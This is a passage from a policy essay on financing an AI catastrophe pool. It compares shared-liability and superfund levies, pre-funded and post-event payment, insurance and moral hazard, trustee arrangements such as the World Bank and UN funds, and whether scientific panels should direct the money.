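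Suppose a disaster costs $200 billion and the developer responsible can pay $80 billion. Its three competitors would split the remaining $120 billion in proportion to their risk scores, so scores of 5, 3 and 2 would mean payments of $60 billion, $36 billion and $24 billion. Friedman suggests that the score could depend on computing power, the size of a company's models and its AI revenue. But a developer could lower all three of these measures only by doing less business or building smaller models, and better safeguards would not change its score. American nuclear fees that depend on a plant's power output have the same flaw.

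An AI superfund would go further and charge companies without requiring proof that any one of them caused a particular disaster. In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) bases the idea on a Vermont law that charges the largest emitters of greenhouse gases for a share of the state's climate costs. A government would add up what it had spent, for instance on recovering from cyberattacks, and then bill the developers whose models had contributed. Frazier would also bill large companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly.

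If a state spent $500 million recovering from cyberattacks and attributed a fifth of the attacks to AI, it would bill developers $100 million in total. A developer with 40 percent of the market would owe $40 million, even if the attackers had never used its models. Frazier thinks dividing the bill may be easier than expected because a few developers dominate the market, but market share is poor evidence of who caused an attack. He acknowledges that companies would probably sue, which could delay payment for years. Such a fund could reimburse a government but would be too slow for emergency relief.

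In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers how to spread the cost across countries. The Paris Convention, which covers nuclear accidents in much of Europe, combines at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country where the accident happens and €300 million from its members jointly. If an AI pool had the same layers, insurers would pay €700 million of a €1 billion loss and the country concerned would pay the other €300 million. The other members would pay only when losses exceeded €1.2 billion.

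Tran does not propose a specific design, but explains why the nuclear scheme would be difficult to copy. Poorer countries might be unable to provide their layer, and countries with hardly any AI industry would object to paying for accidents elsewhere. Nuclear law also makes a single operator responsible for each plant, whereas an AI disaster might involve an American developer, a small company that adapted its model and a hospital that used it. The small company could seldom afford to pay if it alone were responsible. Holding the developer responsible would be more practical, because frontier developers are few and have more money.

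### Money before or after

Speed is the best reason to fill a pool in advance. People who have lost their homes or electricity need help within days, while a charge on developers takes months to collect even if none of them goes to court. After the *Marine Honour* spill, £30 million was due to the oil funds about nine months later, even though they already had a list of payers and decades of practice.

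Keeping money in reserve is expensive, however. If developers could earn 15 percent a year by investing in their business and the pool earned 4 percent on safe bonds, a full pool of $16.3 billion would cost them about $1.8 billion a year in lost returns. That is more than the annual levy in the one percent example. Developers would be right to object if the founders kept collecting after the pool had reached its target. A government short of money would also be tempted to spend a large balance, even when the law reserves it for disasters.

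Companies that owe a post-event levy may fail in the disaster they are supposed to pay for. Tanker spills don't create this problem, because companies import about as much oil after a spill as before it. A nuclear accident can cut the payer's income for years. TEPCO had to pay for Fukushima without income from a reactor in another part of Japan, which restarted only in January 2026, after about 14 years. After an AI disaster, a government might order every developer to switch off similar models, or customers might stop using them. The developers with the least cash would go bankrupt first and leave the others with larger bills.

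A post-event levy does give developers a reason to watch one another. In the example above, the competitor would owe $36 billion after the disaster. If it thought the disaster had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, its expected cost would be $36 million a year, and it could gain by spending up to that much annually on inspections that removed the danger. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety standards, share safety tools and hire outside auditors, and he suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this.

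Developers may find it difficult to inspect one another, because they guard their methods and may not recognise a new danger when they see it. The prospect of large bills after a disaster could also give them a reason to help a competitor hide an accident. A pre-funded pool can create much the same incentive to monitor if every developer must refill it after a payout, and this would also avoid billing them for the whole disaster at once.

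The Japanese response suggests combining the two. The levy could build a reserve for the first weeks of relief, and governments could agree in advance to lend the rest and recover it from developers over several decades. Borrowing $100 billion for 30 years at 4 percent interest would cost about $5.8 billion a year, or 3.9 percent of $150 billion in revenue. If the disaster halved developers' revenue, the same payment would take 7.7 percent of what remained. A levy fixed at one percent would not cover the interest, so the law would have to allow the rate to rise after a disaster. Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers recommends, could reduce the amount that governments had to lend.

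### Would a pool make developers careless?

Any arrangement that pays for a disaster with other people's money is open to the charge of moral hazard. Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that its cap is a subsidy, because it spares the nuclear industry from paying the full cost of a severe accident. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, perhaps sooner than they would from ordinary lawsuits, and both sides can be right. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap limits what companies pay but not how much harm an accident can do.

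How much a liability cap weakens a developer's incentive to be careful depends on what the developer could pay without it. A developer with assets of $100 billion and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of only $100 million a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. A $16 billion cap would reduce that to $16 million, while a $200 billion cap would change nothing. If the pool's founders want to offer a cap, they should therefore set it above what the largest developer could pay, although developers would then have little reason to want one.

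For shared liability, Friedman would require a developer to use up its own money before its competitors pay anything, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He also argues that the moral hazard already exists, since companies that cannot pay for a catastrophe leave the cost to victims. Under his plan, competitors would bear that cost instead, and they are better placed to demand caution.

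This is a good answer, but Friedman doubts that the rule is always wise. Bankruptcy might destroy a developer that was close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful company buy its models. He suggests that competitors could sometimes pay earlier, as a loan that the responsible developer must repay. That exception would need strict limits, because developers in trouble would claim to be indispensable to safety.

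Insurers can also limit carelessness by inspecting the companies they cover, charging the riskier ones more and refusing the worst. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that being insured encourages. He expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers have less reason to leave a company whose product hurts strangers than one whose product hurts them.

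Trout would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer, and would bar them from using an insurer they own. Such an insurer would have little independence, and the developer's own money would be at risk both as policyholder and as insurer. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his framework also explains when insurance fails. A pool that only collected a flat levy and paid claims would have the moral hazard of insurance without the inspections that offset it.

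This objection is more serious when a government promises to pay. *Fukushima nuclear crisis estimated to cost ¥11 trillion*, a 2014 news report on India Environment Portal, includes a warning that nuclear operators would stop recognising the risks if the state covered the cost of accidents. Tran worries that AI companies would keep their profits while taxpayers bore their losses, and that countries might compete by offering the most generous terms.

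Refusing to promise a rescue would not solve the problem, because developers who expect one anyway will still be less careful. Trout calls this charity hazard. A government that sets terms in advance can at least charge for its promise, demand safety inspections and require the industry to repay the money. One that improvises during a disaster has less time to bargain, and Japan was still trying to recover its money 15 years later.

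### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Terrorism insurance in the United States has a government backstop with terms set in advance. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required certain insurers to offer businesses cover against terrorism. If an attack occurs, each insurer pays claims up to a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest if the damage passes a certain threshold. The Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance, unless the total loss exceeds a limit in the law. The surcharge is a levy collected after the event from policyholders, including those the attack did not affect.

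Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy another part of the programme, a yearly exercise in estimating losses from an imaginary attack:

1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario. In 2026, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud company.
2. Insurers estimate their losses. All but the smallest must take part, and at least 90 percent have responded.
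3. They calculate how much would fall on them and how much on the government.
4. A separate organisation combines the answers and passes them to the Treasury without naming the insurers.

In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants releases a lot of radiation and causes more than $240 billion in losses. If revenue stayed flat, the pool in the one percent example would take 160 years to raise that much.

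The theory behind the proposal comes from *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which argues that analysts of frontier AI often cannot list the disasters that might happen, and that people tend to expect only the kinds they have already seen. Writing scenarios deals with that difficulty, and insurers can then price each one. These estimates would be more useful to a pool's founders than a single total, because they could separate costs that arise in the first month from those that arise years later. If hospitals in ten countries would need $5 billion within weeks of a computer failure, then $5 billion is a reasonable target for the reserve, and a loan could cover the later costs.

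The exercise estimates what a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, so it can't be used to set a risk-priced fee. It also relies on insurers, who mainly know what their policies would pay. Many of those policies don't mention AI, and a global disaster would do much of its damage in countries where few people have insurance. The totals would therefore be too low for a worldwide relief fund unless public health and relief experts added the uninsured losses.

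Carpenter and colleagues accept that one AI failure might set off others and do far more damage than a terrorist attack, but they argue that many of the consequences would still be familiar. Insurers can estimate the cost of a long power cut, for example, whether or not AI caused it. They add that people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet the market now covers every region of the United States. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because that market has a government backstop.

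The cost is not a serious obstacle. The whole terrorism programme spends $4 million to $7 million a year, less than half a percent of what the levy would raise in the one percent example. Founders could run the exercise for several years while the reserve filled, and change the target as the estimates improved.

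## Who holds the money, and what may a trustee decide?

A reserve that may go unused for decades needs someone to keep it safe and pay it out promptly. In most large international funds, a trustee does this. The trustee receives, invests, pays out and reports on the money, but the governing board chooses the recipients.

Trustees in private law often have much more power. The founder of a trust can let the trustees decide which members of a large group to help, how much to give them and when, but courts hold those trustees to strict duties. In Guernsey, which has a large trust industry, the founder can remove some of these duties but not the duty to act honestly and in good faith for the beneficiaries, according to Carey Olsen's *An overview of the types and uses of Guernsey law trusts* (2025).

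As a trustee, the World Bank accepts little power and little responsibility. In 2024 it became interim trustee of the Fund for responding to Loss and Damage, which is meant to help developing countries recover from climate disasters. The *Trustee Agreement* between the Bank and the fund limits the Bank to an agreed list of duties and excludes those that trust law would normally add. The Bank doesn't have to check whether an instruction contradicts earlier decisions by the fund's board. A catastrophe pool with this kind of trustee would therefore depend on its board and secretariat to catch mistakes.

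### Three ways to hold a pool

The World Bank is trustee for 26 financial intermediary funds, which are pools of mostly government money with their own governing boards. These funds paid out $10.1 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the World Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024). In the loss and damage fund, the money is supposed to move like this:

1. A government signs a contribution agreement with the Bank and pays. The Bank converts the money to dollars and keeps it apart from its own.
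2. A country asks for a grant, the secretariat checks the request, and the board approves or rejects it.
3. The board sends the Bank a written instruction to pay.
4. The Bank screens the recipient for links to money laundering and terrorism, and then transfers the money.
5. The recipient carries out the project and answers to the board for how it spends the money.

The UN's Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office provides a similar service and holds the Cali Fund's money. The UN's development and environment agencies run the fund with the office, and the biodiversity convention's staff act as the fund's secretariat (Sakshi Post, *Now, companies to use data from genetic resources to contribute*, 2025). Companies pay the office, which passes the money on once the fund's governing body has approved a grant. The office describes its role as impartial and separate from the bodies that do the work.

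In June 2026 the same office published terms of reference for a Digital Cooperation Fund, whose purposes include governing AI in line with human rights (UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, 2026). The fund has six separate funding windows. A catastrophe pool could also use separate windows so that research grants don't use up the money for relief.

A pool can also be its own legal entity and sign contracts, hire staff and pay recipients without going through a host. The oil spill funds have this status by treaty. Private law offers quicker routes, such as a Guernsey foundation. *Guernsey foundations* (2025), by the law firm Walkers, explains that such a foundation has no shareholders but can own assets, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

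The three arrangements have different terms. The first column below is based on the loss and damage agreement, and the second on the UN office's usual practice.

| | World Bank as trustee | UN office | Separate legal entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | The full cost of its services, under a budget the board approves each year | Normally 1% of contributions, and about 7% more for the agency doing the work | The cost of its own staff, bank and lawyers |
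| Audit | Outside auditors examine all the Bank's cash trust funds together each year | Each agency's own auditors examine its part | The entity appoints an auditor |
| Immunity | The Bank's immunities cover the money | The UN's immunities cover the money | None, unless a treaty or the host state grants it |
| If a recipient misuses money | The recipient answers to the board, and the Bank has no duty to recover the money | The agency that received the money is responsible | The entity can sue the recipient |
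| Payment after approval | No fixed deadline | Normally three to five working days once the paperwork is complete | As fast as its own rules allow |

The trustee's fee is usually a small part of the overhead. If a one percent levy raised $1.5 billion a year, the UN office would take $15 million, and the agencies could charge about $97 million on what remained. World Bank funds also pay the bodies that supervise projects. For example, the loss and damage fund set aside $1.6 million for oversight fees on top of a $20 million grant for Nepal.

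Misuse is a bigger concern for a pool that has to spend quickly. If a relief contractor stole $10 million from a pool at the World Bank, the pool's board would have to pursue the money itself. The pool would cover the Bank's legal costs if someone sued the Bank over its work as trustee, unless the Bank had been grossly negligent or had deliberately done wrong. The board could ask for a separate audit of the pool, but only in exceptional cases and at the pool's expense.

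The Bank can also have several roles in the same fund. It houses the secretariats of 18 of the 26 funds and carries out projects for 20. It received 10 percent of the money they transferred between 2020 and 2024. Different units do these jobs, but the loss and damage board had to waive any claim that the overlap creates a conflict of interest. The founders of a catastrophe pool could avoid the problem by barring the trustee from applying for grants.

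Another clause lets each contributor ask for its share of the unallocated money back if the Bank stops being trustee, instead of letting it pass to the next trustee. This suits voluntary donors better than companies that owe a levy. Suppose one developer had paid $400 million of the $1 billion a pool had collected, and $500 million was still unallocated. The developer could take back 40 percent of the unallocated money, or $200 million. A levy pool would need a rule that the money stays in the pool when the trustee changes.

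A fund can be a separate legal entity and still use an outside trustee. Since 2017, most donors to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, have paid its secretariat, which passes the money to the World Bank for safekeeping. This arrangement can help when a payer cannot sign the trustee's contract. In 2016 some funders of CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, could not contract with its trustee and asked to deal with the organisation directly, according to its System Management Office (2016). AI companies might have similar difficulty with agreements written for governments.

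### The dispute over the loss and damage fund

Governments agreed to create the loss and damage fund in 2022 and then argued over who should host it. The United States and other rich countries wanted the World Bank to do it. Devex's *Countries clinch loss and damage fund agreement despite US opposition* reports that developing countries objected that rich countries are the Bank's largest shareholders, that its fees are high and that it lacks a "climate culture". Eco-Business' *Philippines to host 'loss and damage' fund board* adds that the United States appoints the Bank's presidents, and that some countries feared this would give donors influence over how the fund spends its money.

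They also worried that a temporary host would become permanent. The Bank has long hosted the Climate Investment Funds, which were supposed to close under a "sunset clause". Nobody invoked the clause in 2016, and critics of the Bank treated this as a warning, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Selection of World Bank to host new Loss and Damage Fund* (2023).

In November 2023 developing countries agreed to let the Bank host the fund for four years, on 11 conditions by Changemakr Asia's count. The conditions included letting the fund set its own rules and letting countries and communities apply to it directly, without going through a development bank or UN agency. If the Bank failed to meet the conditions, governments could set up a standalone fund instead.

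The agreements that followed protect the board's independence fairly well on paper. The Philippines made the board a legal person so that it could sign contracts. Under the World Bank's *Agreement on the Hosting Arrangements for the Secretariat of the Fund*, the board chooses the secretariat's director, and the Bank may not stop the fund from raising money. But the secretariat is legally part of the Bank, its staff are Bank employees, and it cannot sign contracts itself.

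That left room for a dispute about who signs funding agreements. The trustee agreement requires recipients to have safeguards equivalent to a development bank's, and the board must judge this through a process "satisfactory to the Trustee". The Bank can therefore effectively veto how the board decides who can receive money, although it is not responsible for what happens to the money afterwards.

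The board faced this problem in Manila in July 2026, when it discussed a $20 million programme to help countries prepare their applications. *Loss and Damage Fund Board Meeting Reveals Friction Over World Bank Role* (Hong, 2026) reports that Richard Sherman of South Africa suggested the board's co-chairs could sign the agreements. If the Bank signed them, the board would first have to declare every applicant's safeguards equivalent. Members from the European Union and France opposed letting the co-chairs sign, and the board suspended the item. Hong also reports, from unnamed sources, that the Bank considers the board's method for judging safeguards too vague. Hong writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but Bank representatives at the meeting nodded to confirm Sherman's reading of the agreement.

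The Bank isn't the main reason the fund has been slow. By its June deadline, the fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, against the $250 million it had set aside for its first grants. Only four were ready for a decision in July. The board raised the sum to $342 million but put off all approvals until December to assess more of the requests together. Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026) quotes a campaigner who said that less than $500 million of the $822 million pledged had arrived.

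Nepal's experience is the best test of the fund's speed. After floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,400 people, the government asked for help on 31 August. On 22 October, 52 days later, the board set aside $20 million at its first emergency meeting. That is about 0.4 percent of Nepal's expected rebuilding costs, and Nepal still had to submit a full proposal, with no firm date for payment, according to Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026).

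By November, the fund had still not paid any country. One of its co-chairs told AFP that it is not an emergency fund (Boursorama, *Après la crue au Népal, le fonds pertes et dommages*, 2026). Developing countries asked that month's UN climate summit to tell the board to work out a way to pay quickly, but negotiators removed the explicit request from the final text (Hong, *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance*, 2026).

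A different trustee would not have solved the shortage of money or the backlog of requests. But a catastrophe pool can avoid the argument over safeguards and signatures by assessing likely recipients and signing agreements with them before a disaster. The board would then only have to decide how much to send.

Governments will decide at their 2028 climate summit whether the Bank stays, according to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*. The trustee agreement ends on 31 December 2028 unless both sides extend it. This at least sets a date for the exit, which the Climate Investment Funds' clause did not do in practice.

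### The Windfall Trust

The Windfall Trust is the best-known proposal for a private body to hold AI wealth. The Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on the risks of powerful technology, designed it to receive money from AI companies, including any that signed a Windfall Clause. According to the institute's *The Windfall Trust*, the fund would belong to everyone on Earth and pay people an income, starting with the poorest. It was meant to protect people who lose their livelihoods to AI, so it is a better precedent for a catastrophe pool's legal form than for its spending.

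In *The Missing Institution*, Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, compares a global fund to two existing funds. Alaska pays each resident about $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut the payments when it is short of money. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law gives them a legal right to the money. Yelizarova wants people to have a similarly firm claim on a global fund, but says writing it into law would be one of the main challenges.

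In *Windfall Trust*, an earlier outline, Yelizarova, Elrifai and Freedman listed five legal forms to investigate: a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Gibraltar company, a Singapore company and a waqf (a permanent Islamic endowment). They thought a prototype would take a year and a more sophisticated version over five years.

A catastrophe pool could not copy the trust's promise to pay everyone, because $1.5 billion divided among the world's population is about 18 cents each. Its trustees would have to choose whom to help, and nobody could know in advance who the victims would be. That makes enforcement a problem. Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that courts traditionally required a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustees. If the beneficiaries are all of humanity, each person has too little at stake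 to sue.

Lawyers usually suggest a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Anthropic has one under Delaware law, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with five voting trustees, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It oversees the company's public mission and does not distribute relief money. Guernsey law requires a non-charitable purpose trust to have an enforcer, someone separate from the trustees who holds them to the purpose. A catastrophe pool could appoint a public auditor as its enforcer. Without an enforcer, trustees who choose the recipients themselves would have more power than the World Bank and less supervision.

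Nobody has yet tested the design. The Windfall Trust became a separate non-profit, which CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes as a "policy accelerator". It now collects policy proposals and helps governments plan for economic disruption. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* includes the Trust's national working groups in its list of projects. This work is useful, but it doesn't resolve the legal questions about a global fund.

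### What a catastrophe pool can safely own

Ordinary trustees already invest cautiously. The World Bank aims to preserve the value of the money and usually keeps it in the currency in which the fund will eventually pay (World Bank, *Investment Management of Trust Funds and Financial Intermediary Funds*, 2016). For a fund that supports farming in poor countries, it held high-quality bonds and short-term deposits, and put safety and ready cash ahead of returns (World Bank, *Global Agriculture and Food Security Program Trust Fund*, 2016).

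Trustees of a catastrophe pool have to be even more careful. Suppose a $10 billion pool holds $6 billion in AI companies' shares and $4 billion in safe bonds. If an AI disaster cuts the value of the shares by 70 percent, the pool has only $5.8 billion left when it needs $10 billion. Holding shares across the whole stock market would reduce this risk but not remove it, since a few technology companies make up a large part of the American market.

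The pool could buy options that pay out when AI shares fall. These would help in a moderate crisis, but the bank that sold them might fail in a severe one.

Short-term government debt is the safest main holding for a catastrophe pool. If interest rates rise by two percentage points after a disaster, a ten-year bond loses roughly 16 percent of its value, while a six-month bill loses about 1 percent and pays in full within half a year. The bills should come from several governments, because a disaster could damage the finances or currency of any one of them. The loss and damage fund holds only dollars, which is simpler, but a catastrophe pool that did the same would be more exposed to a disaster in the United States.

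If bills earned 3 percent a year and a mix of shares and bonds earned 6 percent, keeping a $5 billion reserve safely in bills would mean earning $150 million less a year. Money for research grants over the next 20 years could reasonably go into riskier assets, but the relief reserve should not. Founders would have to settle how much risk to take with each before they sign with a trustee, because the World Bank invests under its own policies and not on the board's instructions.

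Safe assets are also useless if the pool cannot sell them or send the money. A failure of AI systems might shut down banks or payment networks for weeks. The pool could keep some cash with central banks in several countries, and give relief agencies part of their money in advance to buy fuel, medicine and radios.

### Could a government freeze the money?

A pool at the World Bank would have strong legal protection. The Bank's treaty limits member countries' power to regulate it, and the Bank maintains that it is not resident in the United States, even though its headquarters are in Washington. The loss and damage agreement extends this protection to the loss and damage fund's money. A single country's sanctions do not bind that fund's trustee, but the trustee may not make a transfer that the UN Security Council has prohibited. The UN's immunities also protect money at the Multi-Partner Trust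 Fund Office from seizure.

Legal immunity doesn't guarantee that a payment will arrive. Dollar transfers usually pass through American banks, which must obey American sanctions, and the United States, as the Bank's largest shareholder, can press its management without going to court. Governments have also frozen money that normally has strong protection. After the Taliban took power in 2021, Washington blocked about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in the United States. A catastrophe pool could face the same problem if an AI disaster struck a country that was under sanctions or that Washington blamed for the disaster.

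A private foundation would be easier to freeze, because its host state could do so under ordinary law. A court could also seize its assets for a creditor. Moving it to a small neutral country would put it out of reach of the developers' home government, but small countries are vulnerable to pressure. Switzerland and other hosts of international organisations can grant immunity by agreement, which would be worth securing before the pool received large sums.

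The founders could also divide the reserve between two trustees in different countries and currencies, each with standing authority to pay the same list of relief agencies. If each trustee held half of a $10 billion reserve, a freeze by one government would leave $5 billion available. This arrangement would add fees and a second set of contracts, and it would need a rule on which trustee pays first so that they don't both pay the same claim. The extra cost would probably be justified for a pool that might have to pay during a conflict between its largest contributors.

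## Should a scientific body run the fund?

A trustee pays whoever the board tells it to pay, so someone else has to decide which dangers to fund, and scientists are an obvious choice. Most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. A board of finance officials would struggle to tell a good proposal for detecting deceptive AI from a worthless one.

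Scientists don't pay the levy either, so they have no reason to keep it low. They may also think further ahead than politicians or company executives, which matters because a disaster might not happen for decades. These are reasons to give scientists influence over how the fund spends its money, but not necessarily to have them run it.

### What experts can rank

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) is an example of the kind of work that a catastrophe pool would need. It examined which of the 302 hazards listed by the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations, could grow into a global catastrophe. The researchers reviewed published research, surveyed specialists and used 254 of the responses. They also consulted experts before the survey to test their approach, and again afterwards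 to discuss the results. They identified ten hazards, including pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, nuclear winter and the failure of essential infrastructure.

A shorter list of hazards helps a fund concentrate its money. If a pool divided $100 million equally among 302 hazards, each would get about $331,000, which might pay for one small study. If the pool covered only ten hazards, each would get $10 million.

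The original list of 302 hazards did not appear to include any from AI, so a survey about that list could not have ranked AI in the top ten. Stauffer and colleagues noticed the gap and discussed AI separately, as a process that could create other hazards or make them worse. A fund that relied on a fixed list could easily miss a new danger, so its experts should be free to add to it.

Their definition of a global catastrophic risk also involves a choice that science can't settle. They use a threshold of 10 percent of the world's population, or about 820 million people, which they admit is arbitrary. They also count events that change humanity's long-term future. A relief fund that used only the 10 percent threshold would pay nothing after a pandemic that killed 50 million.

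Scientists can estimate how many people a pandemic would kill, but they have no special expertise in deciding how many deaths should trigger payments, or whether to help a poor country that has lost 100,000 people before a rich one that has lost $100 billion in property. Governments have a better claim to make these decisions because they answer to at least some of the people affected.

### How independent are the experts?

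The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a global scientific authority on the subject. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, according to its *FAQ*. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

Governments broadly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. But four of its 40 members have their main job at one, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* identifies one member, Joelle Barral, as an executive at Google DeepMind.

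The panel's funding has also drawn criticism. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, three high-income governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth pay for the panel. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that it has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

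These ties don't prove that anyone softened a finding. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, its co-chair Maria Ressa said that power over AI "is concentrating" and that "control is not guaranteed", as quoted in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). AI companies are unlikely to have wanted that message. But conflicts of interest would do more damage in a body that awards grants. Forty people share responsibility for the panel's report, but three reviewers might decide a $2 million grant, and one of them might work for a company that the research could embarrass.

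Disclosure would help if outsiders could see it. Tech Policy Press compares the rules of three other bodies:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

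A grant-making fund should copy the medicines agency, because a rejected applicant could then check whether a reviewer had a stake in the decision.

A scientific body could also exclude company employees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a main committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government. As an option, up to three people with industry ties could join each working group. That would keep some inside knowledge without letting company employees approve the final result. Some conflicts of interest would remain, because industry pays for much of AI research and a university scientist may depend on a developer for grants or computing time.

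Researchers also have their own interests. A committee of AI safety specialists will probably value AI safety research more than hospital drills, and may favour colleagues who use similar methods. In a small field, the people best able to judge an application are often the applicant's friends or rivals. If a scientific body took a share of the levy for its own costs, it would also gain from rating the danger high. A fixed budget, set several years in advance, would reduce that incentive.

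### Bodies that might do the job

Besides the UN panel, the obvious candidates are the International Science Council and a proposed Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks, which would work somewhat like the IPCC but cover every danger that could cause civilisation to collapse worldwide.

| Body | Mandate | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI panel | A yearly report on non-military AI, and shorter briefs | Support from the UN's digital office and other agencies | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
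| International Science Council | To represent science internationally and advise policymakers | A few dozen, based in Paris | Mainly membership dues and outside grants |
| Proposed catastrophic-risk panel | Reports and policy recommendations | 5 to 10 for each working group, plus volunteer experts | Rich member countries would pay the working groups' staff |

Writing reports costs far less than running a catastrophe pool. The IPCC's budget was roughly $4.5 million in 2016, while the one percent levy in the earlier example would raise $1.5 billion, more than 300 times as much. The science council has awarded research grants, but on a far smaller scale. Any of these bodies would first have to hire accountants, lawyers and grant managers, who would soon outnumber the scientists.

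The UN panel would also need a different mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Telling a trustee to send $20 million to one country and nothing to another would be prescriptive. The panel is also not allowed to cover military AI, though a failure in a military system could cause the kind of disaster the pool is for.

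The panel is also not yet a long-term institution. Members serve three-year terms, and governments may decide at a 2027 review whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* argues that the panel needs predictable resources to earn trust, at a time when the UN's regular budget is under strain.

The panel's caution suits an official report better than a prevention fund. Ressa said the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus. Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, separates what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. Governments need to know that difference. But a prevention fund has to spend money on dangers that are still uncertain, because by the time everyone agrees about a new one, it may be too late to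 prevent it.

The proposed catastrophic-risk panel would deal with this by reporting disagreements and unlikely outcomes instead of always seeking consensus. However, its member governments would have to endorse every line of each summary for policymakers by a 90 percent majority. If 190 delegates voted, 20 could block a sentence. A report would take about a year to draft and several more months to review, which is faster than the IPCC's six or seven years but too slow for approving emergency relief. The proposal also does not include a fund.

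Any UN body would face American opposition as well. When the UN was choosing the AI panel's members, an American representative said that the United States "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The panel can publish a report without American support, but the fund would need that support because most of the levy would have to come from American developers.

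### Proposals that combine experts and money

Some proposals for AI funding involve scientists but don't put them in charge of a catastrophe levy. According to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, the UN panel's response to the concentration of AI in a few countries is a Global AI Fund that the UN would help to set up. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* explains that among the ways the Secretary-General has suggested to pay for such a fund is a voluntary contribution from large technology platforms of perhaps 0.01 to 0.05 percent of relevant transactions. On $150 billion of transactions, that would raise $15 million to $75 million. The money is meant to help countries build their capacity to use AI, and disaster relief would need a different fund.

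*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposes that charitable foundations pay for a new institution that brings together AI researchers, social scientists and policy experts. It would help governments coordinate their rules on AI until they create a permanent body. The institution would be well funded, but it is at most a rough model for a scientific body that runs a fund, because its experts would not distribute money from a levy.

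Its main precedent is useful, though. In 1997 the American media owner Ted Turner promised the UN $1 billion. He created a separate foundation to channel the money, and the UN set up an office to oversee how its agencies spent it. Harris and Deb stress that any new institution needs similar checks on its funders. A pool could likewise keep the payers' money away from the experts who advise on it.

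### Separating advice from money

Two large international funds already take advice from scientists but leave spending decisions to others. One is the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The World Bank holds the facility's money, and a council of governments decides how to spend it. The facility's Scientific and Technical Advisory Panel screens larger projects early, before the council votes, and reports whether it agrees with the plan or sees minor or major problems.

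The panel cannot block a project. If it finds major problems, the facility encourages the agency planning the project to discuss them with the panel and later explain what it has changed. Because an agency can respond to an objection and still change very little, it is hard to say how often agencies follow the advice.

The Global Fund gives its experts on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria more power. Its Technical Review Panel examines each country's request and either recommends it or returns it for revision. A country must normally improve a returned request before it can become a grant, but the board makes the final decision on the money. In the fund's early years, when countries competed for grants in rounds, the panel turned down many proposals and the board generally accepted its recommendations.

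Before the experts see a country's request, a formula based mainly on disease burden and income has largely determined how much the country should get. They can therefore tell a government that its malaria plan won't work without deciding whether malaria in one country matters more than tuberculosis in another.

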